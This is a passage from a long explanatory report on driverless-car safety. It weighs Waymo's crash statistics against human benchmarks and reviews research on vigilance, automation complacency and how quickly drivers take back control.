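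The rates of crashes that injured someone were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 81 per cent lower. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside to hurt, which explains some of the gap but can't explain most of it. If all 64 Waymo crashes had been as likely to injure someone as those of the occupied cars, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower, even counting every crash with unknown injuries as an injury crash for both Waymo and human drivers.

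Judging crashes from short written descriptions is subjective, but only very large errors would change the overall result. The driverless Waymos would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they considered too minor. Waymo also supplies its own mileage figures, but it would have to have overstated them about threefold to change the result.

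IIHS acknowledges that the average human driver is an easy standard to beat. But Waymo's crash rate is about a third of the average, while the rate for Goodall's "model" driver was about two-thirds. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because Goodall counted even the lightest bumps, but Waymo seems to do better than a merely attentive driver.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

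Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles as the IIHS study. Its latest published data, which run through June 2026, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below its human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark is much higher than IIHS's human injury rate of 1.49, so it matters how Waymo calculates it.

1. Waymo takes police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars mostly use, which again excludes freeways.

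2. It counts the vehicles that crash rather than the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's cars mostly collide with other people's cars, so the second figure is the right one to compare them with. For the whole United States in 2022, this method gives 3.3 per million miles, and counting crashes gives 1.9.

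3. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The citywide rate is 2.8. For a robotaxi that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8.

4. It corrects for crashes that nobody reported. If the police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true one. In the 2023 paper by Kusano and colleagues, this step raised the benchmark from 1.92 to 2.80.

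The correction for unreported crashes is the step most open to question, because it applies a national estimate to cities where the rate of unreported crashes may differ. Without the correction, the current benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's injury rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo also reports reductions of 95 per cent in serious injuries and 82 per cent in crashes that set off an airbag, both without this correction. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars don't explain the airbag result.

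Waymo cannot yet adjust its comparison for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. According to IIHS, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of people's. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls this difference unexpected. The robotaxis may do more of their driving at night than people do, but IIHS has no mileage by lighting to check this. If they do, the human benchmark is too low, since people crash more often late at night, and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks.

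The benchmark also includes many old cars, which could give Waymo an advantage unrelated to automation. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

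Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025 and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). No type of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

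*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars from every company that files reports with the mix among human drivers. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, as they would if driverless cars reduced them by more than crashes in general. The method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but its findings agree with Waymo's results, which makes it less likely that those results come from a quirk of Waymo's benchmark.

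### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very dangerous fleet could go a long time without one. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long a clean record would have to be before it meant something. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly as deadly as that would get through any single mile without a death with probability *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, and through *n* miles with probability *R*ⁿ. As *n* grows, a clean record becomes harder to explain as luck. Researchers commonly draw the line at 5 per cent, so they need

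*R*ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo has now very nearly covered that distance, mostly by running a taxi service. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

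Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. If driverless cars were about as deadly as human drivers, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths over some 8.8 billion miles to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show that the cars' death rate is 20 per cent lower than human drivers', but criticises the estimate for using a statistical approximation that works badly when crashes are few.

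IIHS found no fatal crashes involving any company's Level 4 cars in its study period. In the same places, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million driverless miles would have produced about one fatal crash, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

For the longer period to June 2026, Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical test. It includes them among crashes with a "serious injury or worse". Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. At most three of the crashes it has classified can therefore have been fatal, while IIHS's human rate would predict about six over that distance. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, three or fewer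 would still occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging but inconclusive, and the count may be incomplete because Waymo leaves a crash out of the category until it has the police report.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, but the results are consistent with the fact that many fatal crashes involve drink or speeding. Alcohol cannot impair the software, and it is designed to keep to the speed limit.

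### Remote assistance

Waymo still employs people to help its driverless cars. The company says a car can contact a remote assistant for more information about its surroundings in "certain challenging or uncommon situations". Waymo says remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason it has been able to expand safely. It also says an independent audit found that the programme follows the industry's best practices.

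Waymo's cars achieved their low crash rate with access to a remote team, which helps only when a car requests it and so does not do a supervising driver's job. The record is good evidence that the cars can do without a person in the driver's seat, but it does not show how they would perform without the remote team.

Outsiders can't easily study the remote team's contribution. The federal crash database uses the same code for someone who gives a car advice and someone who steers it from a distance. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to separate the two and to make every company report its mileage each month by location.

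### Mistakes that a crash rate leaves out

GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) makes the case for deployment. GHSA represents the road-safety offices of the American states. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argues that the standard for automated vehicles must be "progress, not perfection". He wants people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video".

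One video is poor evidence about crash rates, but it can matter more for a robotaxi than for a person, because the rest of the fleet runs the same software. TechSpot reports that Waymo has recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. The recall also shows an advantage of automation, since a company can correct its whole fleet, which nobody can do with 3,900 human drivers. The mistake happened on freeways, which IIHS and Waymo both left out of their comparisons.

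Crash records also leave out other bad driving because it rarely ends in a collision. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* mentions robotaxis that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles and parked in bike lanes. Drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children off, in case a child runs into the road. Most of the time no child does, so a car could break this rule repeatedly and still have no crashes on its record.

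Streetsblog also objects that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds traffic. As a safety argument, this is weak if the passengers would otherwise have gone by car. At Waymo's reported injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced to cause as many injuries. The argument is stronger if the passengers would have taken a bus, because public transport is much safer than driving.

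### What a supervisor could have prevented

The IIHS study gives some idea of how much a supervisor could improve the safety of a car this good. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. In 28 of the 64, the Waymo was standing still, and a supervisor can do little about someone running into the back of a stationary car.

A perfect supervisor who prevented those 10 crashes and no others would have prevented one crash every five million miles, or one in about 85 years of full-time watching at 30 miles an hour. This estimate is rough. A real supervisor would miss some of the 10 and might cause other crashes by grabbing the wheel, though a very alert one might also have avoided a few that other drivers started. The estimate also leaves out crashes too minor to report. Still, it is the best support in the crash data for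 Musk's claim that a supervisor eventually adds little. It supports the claim only for Waymo's cars, on the streets where they were already driving without a supervisor.

The result doesn't carry over to other companies. Driverless cars from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, 38 of them in 2023, and Cruise took the cars off the road that October. IIHS had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used the mileage that companies report to California and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. Waymo's record also doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors on board are safe.

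These records don't show a supervisor's miss rate, because the driverless cars had no supervisor. Comparing supervised and driverless Waymos would at least show whether the person made a difference. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes of supervised Waymos, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so the supervised crash rate can't be calculated. Kusano and colleagues left crashes under supervision out of their 2023 study because it is hard to separate the car's contribution from the person's.

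An older result has the same gap. Teoh and colleagues describe their 68 per cent figure as consistent with a 2017 study in which Google's self-driving cars had 64 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. Google tested those cars with trained operators at the wheel, so the similar figures don't show that the operators were unnecessary.

The IIHS data contain one hint that supervisors prevent crashes. Across all companies, the automated car was or might have been the main contributor in 19 of the 105 police-reportable crashes with no human driver on board, but in only 4 of the 53 with one. We would expect this pattern if supervisors catch some of the car's mistakes but can't stop other people from hitting it. However, the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, and the companies ran their supervised and driverless cars in different places and at different times.

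## Laboratory experiments on how well people monitor automation

Laboratory experiments can measure a miss rate directly because the experimenter decides when the machine fails and counts how many failures each person catches. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, at first with radar operators in mind and later with pilots, plant operators and drivers.

### The clock test

In the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more submarines the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

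In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. This is easy for a minute or two. After half an hour people missed more skips, and they did not improve without a break. Those who rested for 30 minutes after the first half-hour recovered completely.

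Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes Mackworth's result as a drastic fall, but the National Academies put it at only about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, compares results from three laboratories. People detected between about 67 and 85 per cent of the signals at first, and between just over 50 and about 75 per cent after 80 to 120 minutes. They missed many signals from the start, so even a short watch would not have made them reliable.

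Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. Some participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. Others were told beforehand that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then. This briefing had no effect. The telephone call may have worked only because it broke the monotony, but either way, an interruption during the task helped more than a warning beforehand. This is discouraging for carmakers that rely on the owner's manual to warn drivers.

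### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at seeing them, or may want more evidence before reporting one. In the 1960s psychologists began using signal detection theory to tell these two explanations apart. The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher an impression of how much it resembles a signal. Real signals give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless events look like signals, so the watcher has to set a threshold for reporting.

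Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression from a signal and the average impression from a harmless event, in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width,

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

Here hits are the share of signals the watcher reports, false alarms are the share of harmless events the watcher mistakenly reports, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

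Suppose a supervising driver at first intervenes in 84 per cent of real failures and in 16 per cent of harmless situations that resemble them. Then *d′* = 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later the driver catches only 69 per cent of failures. If false alarms have dropped to 7 per cent, *d′* is about 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the driver can tell failures from harmless situations as well as before but has raised the threshold for intervening. If false alarms are still at 16 per cent, *d′* has fallen to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the driver has become worse at telling them apart.

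In a car, a false alarm is a needless grab at the wheel. A higher threshold raises the miss rate, *m*, but it also makes these grabs less frequent and so lowers *c*, the rate of crashes that the supervisor causes. A loss of sensitivity raises *m* without lowering *c*.

Psychologists have disagreed for 60 years about whether people miss more signals over time because their threshold for reporting one rises or because their sensitivity falls. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that in 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a higher threshold, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. The National Academies concluded that a higher threshold is often the cause and that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

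The Dalhousie review raises a third possibility, that the watcher stops paying attention altogether for a while. Someone who is daydreaming or looking elsewhere produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. This is probably the most dangerous of the three in a car, because the driver doesn't respond even to an obvious hazard.

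### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied this research to automated factories and cockpits. She cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This claim is too strong, since people in these experiments got worse but still caught many signals. The rest of the argument does not depend on this claim.

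Bainbridge's first irony is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. Another irony is that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible, but leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are likely to include the hardest ones. The operator also gets less practice than before, even though taking over usually means that something has gone wrong and requires more skill than normal.

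An operator who isn't in control also loses track of what is going on. Bainbridge notes that plant operators working by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how operators in this state may struggle to understand why the automation failed and to choose the right response. A driver who looks up from a phone can see the lorry ahead at once, but may not know that a motorcycle has just moved into the next lane.

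Good automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a problem makes everything look normal until it can no longer compensate. For example, if a car automatically steered against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, the driver would not feel the pull as they would when steering by hand. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

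Bainbridge doubted that simple measures could force operators to pay attention. Managers had tried making them write down instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. Of the ironies Bainbridge describes, this is the closest to the argument that people crash too. Bainbridge calls the checking an impossible task because a computer may weigh more information, and faster, than any person could follow. The point is weaker for driving, because a driver who cannot check the car's calculations can still see that it is drifting towards a barrier.

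Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, not simply the removal of its operator. If nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, then in her view nobody should build the process. By this reasoning, evidence that drivers supervise badly is a reason to demand a better car before removing the supervisor, and does not support letting the same car drive alone.

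A recent simulator experiment suggests that people may not notice their own loss of awareness. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes how participants covered about six kilometres with and without automation. With the automation on, they travelled further before reacting to both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Yet they rated their awareness higher than when they drove themselves.

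Six kilometres takes only a few minutes to drive, so the delay did not depend on a long, dull journey. Some of it may have come from people who had seen the hazard and were waiting to see whether the car would brake, which would make them seem less aware than they were.

### Reliable automation and competing tasks

The experiment that did most to establish automation complacency used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people each complete four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

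The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than those in the switching group.

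The experiment shows that people monitor a machine less closely when it is predictable. It does not show that they monitor a better machine less closely, because the group that did badly included people with constantly poor automation as well as people with constantly good automation. A car that behaves the same way on every commute is predictable in this sense, and one that has just received a software update may be less so.

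The complacency also disappeared when participants did not have to do the tracking and fuel tasks. They then caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This may be the most encouraging laboratory result for supporters of human supervision, because a supervising driver's only official task is to watch the road. But most people buy this kind of car to make driving less work, and many will turn their spare attention to something else.

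The automation in this experiment failed repeatedly, so people could learn from its failures. In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people who only had to watch the automation, and they had more trouble catching it late in the session than early. This is closer to the position of a private owner, who might meet only one dangerous failure in years of driving and would have no earlier ones to learn from.

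### When failures become rare

Research on visual search gives a better idea of how the miss rate depends on rarity. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets on a screen and varied how often one appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

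A much larger effect appeared in a game in which players searched luggage for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Thirty of the 78 kinds of item were that rare.

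These figures give a rough test of the worry that improving a car could make it more dangerous under supervision. The total number of misses depends on how often targets appear as well as on the miss rate. In 10,000 of Wolfe's displays, people would miss 350 targets at the higher frequency and 30 at the lower one, because the miss rate rose about fourfold while the targets became 50 times rarer.

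The luggage game is less reassuring. If one item appears in exactly 1 per cent of bags and another in exactly 0.15 per cent, the game's miss rates imply 80 misses per 100,000 bags for the common item and about 110 for the rare one. Both frequencies are at the edges of broad categories, so this shows only that total misses could rise as an item becomes rarer. They could not keep rising for long, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once supervisors miss 73 per cent of failures, as players did with the rare item, their miss rate can grow by a factor of at most 1.4, so halving the car's failures must reduce crashes. If there is a range in which making the car more reliable causes more crashes, it comes while supervisors are still fairly good at catching failures.

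Missing more rare targets can even be rational. If *p* is the share of events that are real failures, a watcher who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should act only when the evidence favours a failure by at least

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

to one. With equal costs and *p* at 50 per cent, the watcher should act as soon as the evidence leans towards a failure. At 1 per cent, the evidence has to favour failure by 99 to one. A crash costs far more than needless braking, of course, which pulls the threshold back down. For a threshold as low as the one at 50 per cent, a miss would have to cost 99 times as much as a false alarm.

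In earlier research, drivers watching road videos missed more hazards when hazards were rare. Song and B. Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined those data with ratings from 48 other drivers of how hazardous each video looked. Rarity seemed to increase misses even for the most dangerous hazards. However, the viewers were not in danger or in charge of a car.

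Expectations also affect how people use a warning. In the experiments behind *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a sound played the moment a road hazard appeared. People responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard, but took 1.67 seconds when only half did. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 40 metres in the extra time. The two experiments differed in other ways, and people who know a hazard is coming can react to the sound without checking the road. Still, drivers who have heard many false warnings will probably want to check before they react.

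Mind wandering may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and recorded how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets, which fits the idea that a watcher sometimes stops paying attention altogether. Some other misses in this kind of task are slips that happen because people get used to answering "no". People can catch these slips if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer, but a driver can't go back and correct a miss.

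Even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, and the effect has been hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Adding extra targets could help by keeping people used to finding them. Bainbridge warned against doing this with automation, because an operator who sees more failures will stop trusting the system. Staging the failures in a simulator avoids that difficulty. The National Academies cite an experiment in which the vigilance decrement disappeared once people had practised a detection task several hundred times and could do it automatically. An employer could give a safety operator that much practice with staged failures, but a private owner is unlikely to get it.

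No experiment has tested failures nearly as rare as real ones. A car that would crash five times per million miles without a supervisor is worse than the average human driver. Even so, at 30 miles an hour, its supervisor would need to prevent a crash only about once every 6,700 hours. Mackworth's pointer skipped once every 100 seconds, or 240,000 times as often. The experiments give good reason to expect more misses as failures become rarer, but nobody can estimate that car's miss rate from tests with such frequent failures.

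### Watching a simulated car

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) describes the best-known driving version of the clock test. Participants spent 40 minutes on a foggy road in a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed. Most of the other cars at the junctions stood a safe distance back, but a few stuck out into the lane. Participants had to spot these because the automation could not.

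According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), participants detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of an automated drive than at the beginning, and they reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and distressing.

This is stronger evidence about supervision than a test with a skipping pointer, because the participants were looking for hazards on a road. But it was a hard version of the task, because the dangerous cars appeared briefly in fog and differed only slightly from the harmless ones. The National Academies report that signals are easier to detect the longer they stay visible, up to about four seconds. A stationary lorry on a clear day is visible for longer than that. The participants also had nothing else to do, as in the condition where Parasuraman's participants did well, which suggests that performance declined partly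 because the hazards were hard to detect.

Everyone in the experiment was in an automated car, so it does not show how much people's performance would have declined if they had been driving. People who are steering can also get worse at detecting things. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants tracked a target in a driving task while responding to signals for about 12 minutes. Their performance declined even in that short period, especially when the signals came quickly. Part of the decline that seems to come from supervising automation may therefore come from paying attention to anything for a long time.

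Researchers also disagree about whether people get worse at monitoring because of boredom or exhaustion. The remedies conflict, because a bored driver needs more to do and an exhausted one needs less, or a rest. People watching a simulated automated car detect fewer hazards when they have more parked cars to check each minute or can't predict which side of the road to check, which suggests exhaustion. The multitasking study found support for both explanations and for a third, that people lose interest because something else seems more worth their attention.

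Laboratory participants may monitor automation less carefully than owners do, because they risk nothing by missing a hazard. But they may also be more alert, because they know they are being tested and that hazards will come, and they have usually had little time to learn to trust the system.

Trust seems to affect how well people monitor automation. Devdiscourse's *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency* reports on a study in which people's trust in partial automation grew as they used it, whatever they had learned about it beforehand. Those whose trust grew most also reported more mind wandering. This is only a correlation, and people may come to trust the car because their minds wander without consequence. Teaching drivers how the system worked made them quicker to respond when a sudden braking event forced them to take over, but teaching them about its limits had little measurable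 effect.

*Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies for Britain's Department for Transport, likewise concludes that drivers are less attentive, less vigilant and less aware of their surroundings with Level 2 systems than when they drive by hand. The evidence on workload and engagement was mixed. The department wants longer studies on real roads, with adequate samples and proper comparison groups, and warns against applying the findings too readily to newer systems that start manoeuvres themselves.

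### Whether it is complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent, a word that suggests the operator is at fault. An operator with several things to watch can't watch all of them continuously, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever rarely goes wrong. If the best plan is to check a gauge every ten seconds, and a fault shows on it for four seconds, an operator who follows the plan perfectly will still miss 60 per cent of the faults. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the operator looked with how often they should have looked.

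*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of how participants in a flight simulation should divide their attention when one task is automated. The optimal division was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation fell short of this optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient.

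This result is a serious problem for the claim that people start out watching properly and are gradually lulled into neglect, but less of one for the claim that they watch badly, since they fell short of the ideal. It also depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing something.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a less judgemental account of complacency, explaining it by where people direct their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one. They found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Their account fits the 1993 experiment, in which the problem disappeared when participants had no competing tasks.

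Whether a driver misses a failure through laziness or through a sensible division of attention affects the remedy but not *m*. If drivers are looking away because the car almost never fails, telling them to be more responsible will probably achieve little. Looking away may also be sensible for the driver but bad for everyone else, because the driver benefits from reading a message while a pedestrian bears part of the risk.

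Peter Hancock, the human-factors researcher who called the supervisor's role a new job, argues more broadly that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people stare at something they would never choose to watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers of automated cars and military observers show similar declines in realistic settings. That reply is weaker when the car is a simulator, because the experimenter still imposes the task. But a Level 2 car also requires its driver to watch for failures that almost never come, which is very like the situation Hancock considers artificial.

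### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Manzey and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments on the effects of automating more of a job. More automation improved performance while it worked and made performance worse when it failed. Researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Performance after a failure worsened most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Level 2 cars are well past that point, because they choose and carry out actions themselves.

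Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged this in 2020 with data from professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off and doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces. Onnasch's group replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about control rooms, conditions in a private car are very different. Control-room operators train for emergencies, work in teams and have alarms to direct their attention. A supervising driver usually works alone and may have only a few seconds to respond to a failure that triggers no warning. Bainbridge suggested using computers to catch people's mistakes, and not only the reverse. Automatic emergency braking already does this. The person drives, and the car brakes if it detects an imminent collision.

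## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking back control

A driver who notices an automated car's error still has to get back to the controls, work out what is happening and respond sensibly, often within a few seconds. Researchers study this in simulators and on closed tracks, where they can stage the same emergency for each participant. Most of these experiments test drivers on standby, who get a takeover request. Fewer test supervising drivers who get no warning, and in those experiments some drivers do nothing.

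### From the beep to a steady car

Suppose someone is watching a film on a tablet while a Level 3 car drives at 70 mph, and the car beeps because a wreck is blocking the lane ahead. The person has to:

1. notice the beep
2. look up at the road
3. put down the tablet and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals
4. work out what is happening, including what is in the next lane
5. decide whether to brake, steer or do both
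6. act, and then hold the car steady.

The steps in taking back control overlap, and drivers don't all take them in the same order. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), includes experiments on a test track and on public roads. Some drivers looked at the instruments, grasped the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet in quite different orders.

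Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the moment the hazard appears if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Many researchers end the measurement when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. The time budget starts at the same point and ends when the car reaches the limit of what the automation can handle, which in this example is the wreck.

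Takeover quality is how well a person drives after taking back control. Researchers have no agreed measure of it, and use indicators such as how close the car comes to hitting something, how hard it brakes or swerves, and how well it keeps to its lane. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and counted 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, a driver who stops far short of an obstacle scores well on one indicator, but may have braked so hard that the car behind has trouble stopping.

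Takeover time ends when the driver first acts, so it doesn't measure how good the action was. A driver who jerks the wheel after one second without checking the mirror has a short takeover time but may hit a motorcycle. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over did so in 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers given seven seconds took 2.89. The faster group braked more and had less time to check their blind spots.

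### How long people take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph would travel 85 metres in that time, before a typical driver intervened.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between the averages for different conditions, not between individual drivers. The shortest average was 0.69 seconds. The longest was 19.79 seconds, in an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to rush.

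Individual drivers can take much longer than their group's average to take back control. In a 2015 experiment, Melcher and colleagues gave drivers ten seconds to do so. The median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. A car at 70 mph travels about 210 metres in 6.7 seconds.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions, which shows what makes people faster or slower to take back control. The last column converts each time difference into distance travelled at 70 mph.

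| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +42 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +42 m |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s | +37 m |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s | +15 m |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −18 m |
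| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −31 m |
| Request with a sound instead of a visual one only* | −1.41 s | −44 m |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Looking at a screen fixed to the dashboard delays a takeover only slightly, but holding the screen adds more than a second because drivers have to put it down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted display may be safer.

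Drivers with a longer time budget take longer to respond, probably because they use the time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how urgent drivers think the situation is. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though older people have slower reactions in simple tests. It also means manufacturers shouldn't try to make takeover times as short as possible, since a driver who takes four of the ten seconds available may be doing better than one who takes two of three.

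People who never respond have no takeover time and are left out of the experiments' averages, so the 2.72 seconds describes only those who took over. This exclusion may matter little for a driver on standby, because most people react to a loud beep, but it could matter a lot for a supervising driver, who has to notice the hazard unaided.

### How much time the car should allow

Studies commonly give drivers seven seconds to take back control. The review by Liang and colleagues gives reasons to think this is often too short. Drivers in Gold's experiment had a poor grasp of their surroundings even with seven seconds, and a later study concluded that seven seconds would not be enough for most drivers on real roads.

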